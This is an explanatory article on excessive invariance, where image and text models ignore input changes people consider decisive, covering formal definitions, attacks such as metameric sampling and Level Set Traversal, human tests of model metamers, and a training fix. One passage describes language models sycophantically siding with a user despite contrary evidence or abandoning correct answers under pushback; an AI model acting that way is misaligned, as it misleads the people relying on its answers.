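# Excessive invariance: AI models that ignore changes people consider decisive

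## What does it mean for a model to be too invariant?

An AI model is excessively invariant when its input changes in a way that should change its answer, but the answer stays the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They change 20 of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten 3 from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, so that people read it as a 5. Models trained specifically to withstand tampering still classify it as a 3.

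A model is invariant to a change in its input if the change leaves its output the same. Invariance is harmless in itself and often useful. A digit reader would be worthless if its answer changed with the thickness of the pen. Invariance becomes a fault when the model should change its answer and does not, as with the 3 that became a 5. Most research on tampered inputs has dealt with the opposite fault, in which models change their answer because of speckle no person would notice.

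A digit reader is a classifier, a model that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes, here the ten digits. It computes a score, called a logit, for each class and outputs the class with the highest logit. Suppose the original picture gets a logit of 7 for "3" and 2 for "5", and the altered picture gets 6 and 5. The edit changed the logits, but the model's answer is still 3. Two inputs can therefore get the same answer but different logits, which matters for the definitions below.

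Researchers judge whether a model's answer is wrong by comparing it with an oracle, an imagined authority that gives every input its true label. In practice, a group of human labellers serves as the oracle, as it did for the altered digits. Tramèr and colleagues also let their oracle assign a "garbage class" to pictures that nobody would take for a digit.

A change is decisive if it alters the oracle's answer and irrelevant if it doesn't. Papers usually call these semantic and nuisance changes. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) edits arithmetic word problems in two ways. One edit changes a single number so that the old solution becomes wrong, and the other rewords and reorders the whole question but keeps every number. The first edit is decisive, even though it changes far less text. Whether a change is decisive also depends on the task. Changing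 a 3 to a 5 matters to a program that reads postcodes but not to one that only checks whether a form has been left blank.

If the model answered the original input correctly, four things can happen after a change.

| | The model's answer stays the same | The model's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **The oracle's answer stays the same** | Useful invariance: a slightly tilted 3 is still read as 3 | Sensitivity-based adversarial example: faint noise turns the answer from 3 to 8 |
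| **The oracle's answer changes** | Invariance-based adversarial example: the 3 is now a 5, and the model still answers 3 | Useful sensitivity, provided that the new answer is the right one |

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. The last cell includes a proviso because a model may detect that the 3 is gone but wrongly answer 8, which is a more ordinary mistake.

### Two definitions

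Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, define the invariance-based kind with no limit on the size of the change. Write x for a legitimate test input, x* for the altered one, O for the oracle and G for an output of the model. Then x* is an invariance-based adversarial example if an algorithm has produced it from x and

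G(x*) = G(x), while O(x*) ≠ O(x).

G can be the model's final answer, its logits, or the values at an inner layer. Identical logits guarantee an identical answer, so matching the logits is harder than matching only the answer. The inputs that G maps to the same output as x form the pre-image of G(x), and an attacker exploiting invariance searches this set for an input that people would label differently from x. The definition builds on *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), which divides the errors of deep networks on unusual inputs into two complementary sources, sensitivity and invariance.

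Tramèr and colleagues add a limit on the distance between the original picture and the altered one. Distance can be measured by the number of pixels changed, written ℓ0, or by the largest change to any single pixel, written ℓ∞. For example, a row of four pixels might have brightness values 0, 0, 1, 1, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A copy with values 0, 0.9, 1, 1 is at an ℓ0 distance of 1 and an ℓ∞ distance of 0.9. A copy with values 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 is at an ℓ0 distance of 4 and an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1. The two measures rank the copies in opposite order, and neither depends on what the picture shows. The altered 3 is at an ℓ0 distance of 20 from the original. Work on MNIST commonly allows ℓ∞ distances of 0.3 or 0.4.

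The Greek letter ε (epsilon) stands for the largest distance allowed. Let f(x) be the classifier's final answer, and let x be an input that it labels correctly. For Tramèr and colleagues, x* is an ε-bounded invariance-based adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

1. f(x*) = f(x): the model's answer has not changed.
2. O(x*) ≠ O(x), and O(x*) is not the garbage class: people now see a different digit, and it is a digit.
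3. ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε: the altered picture lies within the allowed distance.

Without the clause about garbage, anyone could score a success by scribbling over the 3 until no answer was right.

Their definition of the sensitivity-based kind requires only that f(x*) ≠ f(x) within the same distance, without reference to the oracle. It assumes that no change as small as ε can alter the true label, but the 3 that became a 5 violates that assumption at distances researchers routinely use. Jacobsen and colleagues avoid the assumption by including the condition O(x*) = O(x) in their definition.

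### Are these just ordinary errors?

A sceptic could object that excessive invariance is just a new name for ordinary misclassification, because the altered picture is a 5 and the classifier labels it a 3. This objection has considerable merit.

Whether an example is invariance-based depends on the starting input as well as the final one. If the starting point is the original 3, the altered picture is an invariance-based example, because the oracle's label changes from 3 to 5 while the model's stays at 3. But someone could produce exactly the same image by editing a different picture, a 5 that the model classifies correctly. The oracle's label would then stay at 5 while the model's changed from 5 to 3, making the image a sensitivity-based example.

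Without a limit on how far the altered picture may be from the original, the term means little, at least where only the final answer counts. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the attack is then trivial. Given an 8 that the model reads correctly, one can find another digit in the test set that it misreads as an 8 and present that as the "altered" version, so any ordinary test error qualifies. Requiring that an algorithm produce x* from x does little to prevent this, since looking up a misread digit is also an algorithm. Requiring the logits to match is a better safeguard, because a misread digit will rarely agree with the given 8 on all ten scores. Tramèr and colleagues study only final answers, so they bound the distance instead. With this bound, the starting picture also matters. For example, a change of size ε might turn a 3 into a 5 that the model still reads as a 3. If the model's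 answer stays the same within ε of every 5 it reads correctly, a search within ε of those 5s will not find the misread one, but a search within ε of the 3 can.

The sceptic is right that the concept adds no new class of wrong answers, but it does change which wrong answers get counted. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), a thesis on learning theory, compares two measures of robustness. Both look at all inputs within a set distance of a test input, the "ball" around it. The constant-in-the-ball measure compares the model's answer at each point with the true label of the original input, while the exact-in-the-ball measure compares it with the true label at that point. Only the first can be computed from a test set's existing labels, but it counts a model as correct when it classifies the new 5 as a 3. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) draws a similar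 distinction, which disappears when the model is correct on the originals and the altered images look similar to people. The exact measure counts the misread 5 as an ordinary error, so the sceptic needs no special term for it, but somebody has to label the altered images.

A measure that rewards only steadiness can also give a perfect score to a useless model. Jacobsen and colleagues describe a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. No perturbation can change its answer, so it is perfectly robust in the sensitivity sense, and the pre-image of that answer is the entire input space. The same problem arises in tests of moral judgement in language models. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) notes that a model with generic, template-like output would score as perfectly invariant and show no sensitivity at all.

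Jacobsen and colleagues also constructed an example using two spheres with a common centre in 500 dimensions, the inner with radius 1 and the outer with radius 1.3. The task is to classify points by which sphere they lie on, which can be determined from their distance to the centre. The classifier computes that distance from only 490 of the 500 coordinates and compares it with a threshold between the two radii. It classifies almost all ordinary test points correctly.

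A point on the inner sphere can be moved to the outer sphere by stretching only the ten coordinates the classifier ignores. If the other 490 coordinates give a length of 1, the ten need a length of about 0.83, because 1² + 0.83² is roughly 1.3². The classifier still labels the point "inner" because its calculation uses only the 490 coordinates, which haven't changed. A point can also stay on the outer sphere while its label changes to "inner", if the 490 coordinates shrink until the computed distance drops below the threshold and the other ten grow to make up the missing length.

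The first attack works only from the inner sphere and the second only from the outer one. Both end among outer points with too much of their length in the neglected coordinates, so one could again argue that they expose a single defect. A tester would still miss it if they started from inner points, kept them on their sphere and looked only for changed answers.

### The same fault in text and in scores

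The first definition applies to text models as well as image models, because it requires only an input, an output and an oracle.

A language model is a program that continues a text by predicting the next word or fragment, one at a time; a chatbot's reply is such a continuation. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing and then, usually, on human feedback. People compare answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns from their comparisons to score answers as people would. Further training then steers the language model towards answers that score well. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, distinguish reward models that output only a number from those that write their verdict as text. An ordinary language model can also grade answers when prompted to, and is then called an AI judge.

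A model can be too invariant to changes in a question, a fault that Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) call undersensitivity in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*. They gave a model a passage about Fort Caroline, which the Spanish captured and renamed San Mateo. When asked what Fort Caroline became, the model answered "San Mateo" with a probability of 98%. They then replaced the fort in the question with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and the model gave the same answer with a probability of 99%. The correct response was that the passage gives no answer. The model had that response available, so it is a real label and not the garbage class.

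Newer models make mistakes on related edits. In an old riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) has him leave on Monday instead, which removes the trick. Across 30 such pairs, nine recent language models with extended reasoning switched off solved 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones. These mistakes fit the definition less closely, because a model that now says the horse is named Monday has changed its answer, even though it still treats the question as a trick.

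When a user's claim conflicts with evidence, the input is the whole conversation, and the oracle is a careful reader who answers from what the conversation supports. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses a question about who composed a certain Violin Concerto No. 1. Suppose a user insists on Tchaikovsky, and a reference note then credits the piece to Max Bruch. The note is a decisive change. A model that sides with the user with or without the note is excessively invariant to evidence. This is a form of sycophancy, which means giving a user's stated view more weight than its support warrants. Sycophancy can also be the opposite error, excessive sensitivity to an irrelevant change. In another of the paper's examples, a model correctly calls Brendan Canty a musician, but changes its answer to poet when the user asks whether it is sure and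 offers no new information.

A reward model takes an answer as input and outputs a score. Huang and colleagues plant a single error at different places in long answers and check whether reward models detect it. If the error doesn't change the score, the reward model has ignored a decisive change, since a competent reader would mark the answer down.

But scores come in degrees, so *Reward Blindness* (Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no condition with a quantity. It measures the absolute difference in average reward between outputs that contain a given error and outputs that do not. If the difference is zero, the reward does not separate the two groups on average. Individual scores can still differ, so this condition is looser than one on a single pair. The paper's example comes from models that write database queries. One query counts the female students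 correctly but pulls in a table it does not need, and a reward that checks only the count gives it the full score.

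## How do researchers show that image classifiers ignore what people see?

A classifier almost never gives two different photographs identical scores, so researchers have to construct one of the two images to demonstrate excessive invariance. Depending on the method, they change the picture while holding fixed all of the classifier's scores, its confidence in one class, or the values at one of its inner layers.

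### Swapping the part a classifier does not use

Most networks lose information as they compute. For instance, a common operation replaces every negative number with zero, so later steps can't distinguish −2 from −5. Researchers therefore can't work backwards from the logits to the image. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* avoids this problem by using a fully invertible network, in which every step has an exact inverse. The network's output contains as many numbers as its input. For a digit image of 784 pixels, ten of those numbers would be the logits, and the other 774 would not be used to classify the image.

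Write F for the network, s for the logits and n for the leftovers. The attack, which the paper calls metameric sampling, combines two images:

1. Run image A through the network and keep its logits, s_A.
2. Run image B through the network and keep its leftovers, n_B.
3. Join the two and run the network backwards: x* = F⁻¹(s_A, n_B).

Running x* forwards returns s_A and n_B, so x* has exactly the logits of A.

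In a toy version with two pixels, the "logit" is the sum of the pixels and the leftover is the first pixel minus the second. Image A has pixels 5 and 3, so its logit is 8 and its leftover is 2. Image B has pixels 1 and 9, so its logit is 10 and its leftover is −8. Combining A's logit with B's leftover gives a hybrid with pixels 0 and 8. The hybrid is dark on the left and bright on the right, like B, but it has A's logit.

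The same thing happened with photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection with 1,000 classes. The hybrids looked like B, sometimes with coloured blotches, but the network gave them the same 1,000 class scores as A. The network was a reasonable classifier for its time. Its top answer was wrong on 29.5% of ImageNet's validation photographs, compared with 24.7% for ResNet-50, a widely used network, and 30.4% for the smaller ResNet-18.

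The experiments on digits suggest that a hybrid with B's leftovers resembles B because of how the network was trained, not simply because the leftovers vastly outnumber the logits. A second classifier that received only the leftovers misread 0.34% of test digits, compared with 0.39% for the logits, so the leftovers held everything needed to identify the digit. The researchers then retrained the network with an added penalty for leaving such information in the leftovers. The number of leftovers stayed the same, but swapping them now changed only the style of the digit, and the second classifier's error rose to 27.7%.

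Jacobsen and colleagues designed the sphere classifier described earlier to ignore ten coordinates, but training also produced the fault in this simpler setting. In the 2018 paper, an invertible network trained on 500,000 examples learned to separate two spheres in 100 dimensions and classified every held-out point correctly. Metameric sampling still revealed directions in which points could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's classification.

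The fault might still be peculiar to invertible networks, so the researchers also attacked ResNet-152, an ordinary one. They took an image x̃ and adjusted its pixels to reduce the average squared difference between its logits and those of another image x:

(1/1000) Σₖ (G(x)ₖ − G(x̃)ₖ)²

They used gradient descent, which repeatedly makes the small change that lowers a quantity fastest. After 3,000 steps, with no limit on how much the pixels could change, they had images of one thing with approximately the logits of another. These images are weaker evidence than the hybrids, because the procedure starts with a picture of B and looks for any change that produces the logits of A. That is close to the standard way of making a targeted adversarial example, which makes a model give a particular wrong answer.

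### Walking from a goose to a terrier

*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) introduces Level Set Traversal, an algorithm that looks for a whole path of images instead of a single one. Classifiers usually convert their logits into probabilities, and the probability of a class is the model's confidence in it. All the images with the same confidence in a class form a level set. The algorithm starts from a source image, such as a goose, and moves towards a target image, such as a Scottish terrier, while keeping the confidence in "goose" high.

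The method uses the gradient of the loss. The loss is a number that rises as the confidence in "goose" falls, and its gradient g lists how fast the loss changes with each pixel value. A small change v to the image alters the loss by about g·v, the sum of the products of matching entries. If v is at right angles to g, that sum is zero and the confidence barely moves. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 150,528 numbers, so there are 150,527 independent directions at right angles to g.

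At each step the algorithm updates the current image x, given the target x_t, as follows:

x_new = x + η(Δx − c·g) + r, where Δx = x_t − x and c = (g·Δx) / ‖g‖²

Δx is the direct route to the target. Subtracting c·g removes the part of that route that would change the loss, and η, set to 0.01, keeps the step short. The last term, r, is a step against the gradient that changes each pixel value by at most 0.002. It restores confidence lost when the straight step leaves the curved level set. The algorithm runs for 400 steps but stops early if confidence falls more than 0.2 below its value for the source.

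To illustrate one step, suppose an "image" has only two numbers, p and q. The loss is (p² + q²)/2, the current image is (1, 1) and the target is (5, 3).

- The loss is 1 and its gradient is g = (1, 1). The direct route is Δx = (4, 2).
- g·Δx = 6 and ‖g‖² = 2, so c = 3 and Δx − c·g = (4, 2) − (3, 3) = (1, −1). This is at right angles to g, since 1 − 1 = 0.
- With η = 0.1, the image moves to (1.1, 0.9), where the loss is 1.01. A tenth of the direct route would have led to (1.4, 1.2) and a loss of 1.70.
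- With r = (−0.01, −0.01), the image ends at (1.09, 0.89), where the loss is 0.99. It is slightly closer to the target than before.

Removing one direction eliminates most of the route in two dimensions but usually very little of it in 150,528, so the algorithm can move almost straight toward the terrier. Balasubramanian and colleagues attribute the method's success partly to the large number of directions available.

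An ordinary ResNet-50 classified every image on the path as a goose with very high confidence, though the last one looks like a terrier. The researchers got the same result for every pairing of a goose, a terrier, a meerkat, an academic gown and a cleaver. They also tested blends of the original photograph and the final image, which lie on a straight line between the two. Confidence in "goose" stayed high along the whole line and dropped sharply just beyond its end. The researchers describe the region labelled "goose" as a star, with straight arms reaching from the original photograph towards images of other classes, perhaps one for each such image.

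They then measured the effect on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with five targets for each. They tested ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a vision transformer (a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches). They also tested a version of each given adversarial training, which teaches a model to keep its answer when an attacker slightly alters the image. These "robust" versions were trained against changes of up to 4/255 (about 0.016) per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

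| Model | Typical difference from target (root mean square) | Largest difference from target | Confidence at the source | Average confidence on the straight lines | Average confidence in the triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.008 | 0.046 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.029 | 0.746 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.011 | 0.116 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
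| DeiT-S, robust | 0.046 | 0.821 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

The corners of each triangle are the source image and two of the algorithm's final images, and each point inside is a blend of all three. High confidence throughout a triangle means the model gives the same answer across the whole area, not just along the edges.

The table only partly supports the conclusion that Balasubramanian and colleagues draw from the ResNet-50 figures, that adversarial training makes under-sensitivity worse. The triangle figures rise from 0.56 to 0.83 for ResNet-50 but fall for DeiT-S. For both designs, the final images for the robust version are further from the target, and some show traces of the source, so the algorithm gets less close to a clean picture of the other class.

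A model's confidence tends to be higher across a triangle whose corners stop short of their targets. When the researchers stopped the algorithm early on the ordinary ResNet-50, after 100 steps, the average triangle confidence was 0.91. After 200 steps it was 0.70. The typical difference from the target was then 0.052, compared with 0.029 for the robust model. Incomplete progress probably doesn't explain the whole gap for ResNet-50, because 0.70 is well below 0.83.

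Results on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, are similarly mixed. In three robust networks, confidence was no more than 0.1 below its level on the source image across more than 99% of the triangle, compared with 81% in an ordinary network. But the robust networks' average confidence on the source images was only 0.63 to 0.75, which makes that standard easier to meet. Inside the triangles, their average confidence ranged from 0.79 to 0.89, compared with 0.86 for the ordinary network.

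### Is the final image just a terrier with noise?

For an ordinary ResNet-50, the final image differs from the terrier photograph by about 2 of the 255 brightness levels on average, and by about 12 at the most altered value. Relative to that photograph, it is an ordinary adversarial example, a terrier with faint noise that the model calls a goose. If the model labels the untouched photograph correctly, it is hardly ignoring the terrier, though faint noise is enough to change its answer.

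Balasubramanian and colleagues reply that the two kinds of image differ in how they connect to real geese. They made standard targeted adversarial examples for 1,000 pairs of photographs and measured the model's confidence along the straight line from each example to the real photograph of the class it imitated. The model was confident at both ends, but its median confidence fell almost to zero in the middle. Along the lines from Level Set Traversal's final images, it stayed close to 1. Those images therefore lie in the same continuous region of high confidence as the real goose, while ordinary adversarial examples are cut off from it, at least along the straight line.

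This difference is real, but it concerns the images along the path more than those at its end. Halfway along the line, a person would see a goose and a terrier superimposed, and "goose" is a defensible answer. It becomes plainly wrong only near the terrier, where the images are also close to being ordinary adversarial examples. The algorithm also needs an adversarial step, r, which restores confidence, to get close to the target image. Without r, the typical difference from the target was 0.093 instead of 0.008. With r limited to 0.0002 per pixel value, it was 0.007.

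The evidence is stronger for the robust models. Their final images look much more like the target than like the source, but they differ from the target by 0.7 or 0.8 at the most altered value, far more than the 0.016 the models were trained to withstand. Standard small-perturbation attacks therefore don't explain the result.

### Asking people to recognise the images

In both papers, the researchers judged what the images show mainly by looking at them or by using numerical measures of similarity. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) instead asked people what they saw in the images, in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

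In colour science, metamers are lights with different mixtures of wavelengths that look identical. A model metamer is an image or sound that differs from a natural one but produces nearly the same values at some stage of a network. Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, had introduced such stimuli for vision and hearing. The 2023 study made them as follows:

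1. Feed a natural image or sound to the network and record the values A at the chosen stage.
2. Start from random noise and record its values A′ at the same stage.
3. Adjust the noise by gradient descent, over 24,000 steps, to reduce ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖. The network itself stays fixed.
4. Accept the result only if it matches the original better than chance, judged against a million random pairs of natural stimuli, and if the network assigns both to the same class.

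If a network ignores only what people also ignore, people should recognise its metamers. This test differs from the two above because it starts from noise, and nothing in the procedure pushes the image towards a wrong class such as terrier. If people cannot recognise the result, the network did not need some of the features that people rely on.

The vision experiments used 400 photographs from 16 categories, such as bears, boats and chairs. Each participant saw only one version of each photograph, either the original or a metamer, for 300 milliseconds. After a patch of noise, the participant clicked on one of 16 icons, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. In the hearing experiments, participants listened to two seconds of speech and picked the word in the middle from 793 possibilities, so guessing would be right about 0.13% of the time. After exclusions, the vision experiments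 had 270 participants and the hearing experiments had 120.

In earlier laboratory tests, people identified 89% of the natural images and 86% of the natural words, and online participants did about as well. Their accuracy was close to chance on metamers from the last stages of the vision networks. This held for five standard networks and for five more trained on larger image collections. Recognition also fell sharply at the late stages of both hearing networks, whose metamers sound like noise. The networks still identified the metamers as well as they did the originals, as step 4 ensured.

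Metamers from a network's early stages usually resemble the original image closely, but people recognize them less and less well as they come from later stages. When a stage maps two inputs to the same values, no later stage can separate them, so the set of metamers can grow but not shrink. *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* describes the same pattern in models of human vision, where any two images that match at an early stage also match at later ones. The test therefore also indicates where in a network the excessive invariance arises, which comparing final answers cannot do.

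Changes to training mostly failed to make metamers from the networks' last stages recognisable to people. Self-supervised networks, which learn without labels by giving similar values to different crops of the same photograph, also produced metamers that people recognised at close to chance. Training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not help either.

Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable for every vision model tested and for most of the hearing models, while random noise of the same size did not. Metamers from late stages were still harder to recognise than natural stimuli. In the McGovern Institute's *Study: Deep neural networks don't see the world the way we do*, Feather said of adversarial training that "we don't really know why it has that effect". Greater resistance to attack doesn't seem to be the reason. Across 25 adversarially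 trained vision models, Feather and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between robustness and the recognisability of last-stage metamers, which was not statistically significant. They also compared two equally robust versions of an older network, AlexNet, that they had modified. The version that filtered out fine detail before shrinking its internal images had much more recognisable metamers.

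This can be true even though the robust ResNet-50 kept its answer over a larger area in the Level Set Traversal test, because the two tests measure different things. Metamers start from noise and match thousands of values inside the network, so they sample its invariances without targeting a particular wrong picture. Level Set Traversal moves an image toward one from another class while preserving only the model's confidence in the original class. A model could therefore discard less of what people see and still remain confident across wide areas between images.

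### Whose invariances are they?

Feather and colleagues tested whether metamers are unrecognisable to people because networks in general need less information than people do. They showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet-50 were mostly as unrecognisable to other networks as to people. Across 219 stages of vision models, the metamers that people recognised best were generally also the ones that other networks recognised best. These results suggest that much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network, rather than something the task permits every network to ignore.

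If so, an image that matches the inner values of several networks at once should be easier to recognise, because each network constrains the peculiarities of the others. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested this by switching to a different network every ten steps while generating an image. Late-stage metamers from single networks, including a vision transformer, remained unrecognisable, but those from a mixed set of four convolutional networks (the older design that includes ResNet) were recognisable.

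Transformers behaved less predictably. A set of ordinary transformers produced images that were neither natural-looking nor recognisable, while a set of robust ones produced natural-looking images that other networks often misclassified. Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with about 25 other networks and judged by eye what people would see, so their results for transformers need a test with human participants.

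A larger comparison of newer designs also suggests that invariances differ between kinds of network. In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) compared 80 vision networks from 15 families, including several kinds of transformer. They fitted each network to brain scans so that it predicted how a person's visual cortex responds to a picture. They then made 9,000 metamers, each designed to preserve the predictions of one whole family.

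To measure how well a metamer worked, the researchers divided the change in predicted response by the typical difference between two unrelated photographs. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the metamer changed the prediction as much as swapping in a different photograph would. The average was 0.09 within the family of networks that produced the metamer and 0.41 in other families. Some advantage within the family is inevitable because the procedure optimises for it. The 0.41 is more informative because it shows that a change with little effect on one family's predictions often has a substantial effect on another's. The study measured predicted brain responses and did not test whether people could recognise the metamers.

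Individual people may also have peculiar invariances. Researchers cannot construct a metamer for one person, as they can for a network, because that would require detailed access to the person's brain. Feather and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that changes to training and design greatly reduced the networks' peculiar invariances. A recognition system therefore need not have them to the degree that standard networks do.

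### From constructed images to photographs

These methods show that a classifier can give the same output for a picture of a terrier as for a picture of something else, or of nothing at all, but not that it overlooks terriers in everyday photographs. ResNet-50 gives the right label, out of 1,000, to about three quarters of ImageNet's validation images, which it could not do if it ignored their content. The methods also don't establish how often such pictures occur outside the laboratory.

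Metamers are the furthest from ordinary use. Many look like static, which Tramèr and colleagues would put in their garbage class and exclude from their definition. A model that must choose among 1,000 classes cannot reject static and was not trained to. Feather and colleagues similarly argue that many different functions fit the same training images, so it is unsurprising that networks agree on natural images and differ on others. The invertible network's hybrids partly avoid this objection because they look like photographs of recognisable things.

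Feather and colleagues tested whether metamers predict trouble with unusual but real pictures. They compared the recognisability of last-stage metamers from 26 vision models with the models' accuracy on two sets of difficult images, one of photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage, and the other including line drawings and silhouettes. The correlations were −0.16 and −0.17, and neither was statistically significant, so the metamer test is a poor guide to a model's reliability on these images.

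The results matter more when an attacker or a program searches for inputs that produce a desired output. For example, a program might clean up a noisy recording by adjusting it until a speech network's internal activations match those for clear speech. Feather and colleagues expect that invariances people don't share would hinder such uses, because a sound can closely match the activations for clear speech and still be unintelligible to a listener.

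## Why does ordinary training let a model ignore decisive features?

Ordinary training checks whether a classifier labels each training example correctly, but not which features it uses. If either of two features in an image is enough to determine the label, a network can learn one, ignore the other and still get a perfect score. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* identifies this as a major cause of excessive invariance. Its argument is about cross-entropy, the quantity that classifier training usually minimises.

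### What cross-entropy rewards

The cross-entropy loss on one example is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99, regardless of how the model arrived at p.

The argument also uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the ten digits are equally common, the uncertainty about which digit an image shows is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. A feature that determines the digit carries 3.32 bits about the label, and one that reveals only whether the digit is odd or even carries 1 bit. Minimising cross-entropy raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the labels and the logits.

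Write x for the image, y for its label, z_s for the logits and z_n for the invertible network's leftovers. Since the logits and leftovers together determine the image, they contain exactly as much information about the label as it does:

I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n | z_s)

- I(y;x) is the information that the image carries about the label.
- I(y;z_s) is the information that the logits carry about it.
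- I(y;z_n | z_s) is what the leftovers add for someone who already knows the logits.

Suppose the logits settle the digit. The equation then reads 3.32 = 3.32 + 0, and cross-entropy has nothing left to gain. The zero doesn't mean that the leftovers contain no information about the digit, only that they add nothing to the logits. The same total can be split the other way:

I(y;x) = I(y;z_n) + I(y;z_s | z_n)

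If the leftovers also determine the digit, the equation is still 3.32 = 3.32 + 0. The digit experiment described earlier came close to this case, since a second classifier could identify the digit from the leftovers alone. Cross-entropy doesn't penalise this duplication, which becomes a problem when the features behind the logits stop predicting the label but those in the leftovers still do.

### One pixel that gives the answer away

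The researchers created that situation with shiftMNIST, a modified set of digit images. In one version, each training image has an extra pixel on its left border, and the pixel's position reveals the digit. The test images lack this pixel. In the other, each digit has its own type of background texture in the training images but a random type in the test images. People can still read the digits in both versions.

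| Network and loss | Test error, pixel removed | Test error, textures randomised |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

Random guessing would give an error rate of 90%. All of these networks made almost no errors on the training images. An invertible network trained with cross-entropy classifies ordinary MNIST digits almost perfectly, so the extra pixel kept this network from learning much of what it could have.

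The paper reports improvements of up to about 38 points for the pixel version and 28 for the textures. Those figures reflect two changes, because they compare a ResNet trained with cross-entropy to an invertible network trained with the new loss. With the same architecture, the new loss reduces the error by 22.4 points for pixels and 13.7 for textures. With the same loss, replacing the ResNet with the invertible network reduces it by 16.7 and 14.1 points. The architecture therefore mattered about as much as the loss in the textured version.

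Removing the pixel is an irrelevant change, so a network that changes its answer is, strictly speaking, too sensitive. The errors are only indirect evidence of excessive invariance. They suggest that the network hadn't learned the digits' shapes, because it could still have used them without the pixel. The textured version is a more direct test. Putting a 3 on the texture that accompanied 7s in training has the same effect as replacing the digit in a training image of a 7. A network that still answers 7 has ignored a decisive change, although the reported error rates don't separate this mistake from others.

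### A contest over the leftovers

The new loss, called independence cross-entropy, is the penalty on the leftovers mentioned earlier. It relies on a second classifier that receives only the leftovers. Training works as a contest:

1. The second classifier learns to predict the label from the leftovers.
2. The main network learns to predict the label from its logits, while changing its leftovers so that the second classifier fails.
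3. The second classifier adapts to the new leftovers, and the contest continues.

For a single training example, the combined loss is −ln p_s + ln p_n, where p_s and p_n are the probabilities that the main network and the second classifier give to the correct label. The main network minimises this loss and the second classifier maximises it. If p_n is 0.9, the second term is −0.11. If the second classifier can only guess among ten digits, p_n is 0.1 and the term is −2.30, so the main network can lower the loss by removing information about the label from its leftovers.

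An ordinary network could make the second classifier fail by discarding the information. An invertible network can't discard anything, so it must move the information into the logits or into some combination of logits and leftovers. The researchers also added a term that makes training more stable and encourages the two parts to be independent. The new loss didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary MNIST, where the test error was 0.38%.

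The paper supports the method with a theorem about what happens when the data change. It makes three assumptions:

1. I_train(y;z_n) = 0: in the training data, the leftovers carry no information about the label.
2. I_shift(y;z_n) ≤ I_train(y;z_n): they don't become more informative after the shift.
3. I_shift(y;z_s | z_n) ≤ I_shift(y;z_s): after the shift, knowing the leftovers doesn't make the logits more informative about the label.

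The stated conclusion is I_shift(y;z_s) = I_train(y;x), so under the shift the logits still carry as much information about the labels as the training images did.

The proof in the appendix establishes a weaker result than the stated conclusion. The first two assumptions make I_shift(y;z_n) zero. By the chain rule and the third assumption, the logits then carry at least as much information about the label as the shifted image does. They can't carry more, because the network computes them from that image. So I_shift(y;z_s) = I_shift(y;x), where both quantities are measured on the shifted images, not the training images. To reach the stated conclusion, one must also assume that the information about the label survives the shift. A test set of blank images satisfies all three assumptions with every quantity equal to zero, but the stated conclusion would require the logits to carry 3.32 bits.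 ShiftMNIST meets the additional assumption because its shifted images still contain the digits.

The third assumption is also stronger than it looks. For example, an image might have only two features, a pixel and a digit, each either 0 or 1, and both equal to the label during training. A network could use the pixel as its logit and store in the leftovers only whether the pixel and digit agree. This loses no information, because the pixel and the record of agreement determine the digit. Since the pixel and digit always agree during training, the leftovers contain no information about the label. The network therefore satisfies the new loss perfectly while basing its answer on the pixel alone. If the pixel becomes random at test time, the answer is no better than a guess. The third assumption excludes this case, because the digit could then be recovered only from the logit and the leftovers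 together. But the assumption concerns the trained network as well as the images, and the contest doesn't guarantee that it holds.

In practice, the first assumption doesn't hold exactly either. In the earlier digit experiment, after the contest, a classifier trained on the leftovers still did far better than guessing. The theorem also concerns the information in the logits, which doesn't ensure that the highest logit belongs to the right class. The remaining errors of 34.7% and 60.0% on shiftMNIST are therefore compatible with the theorem.

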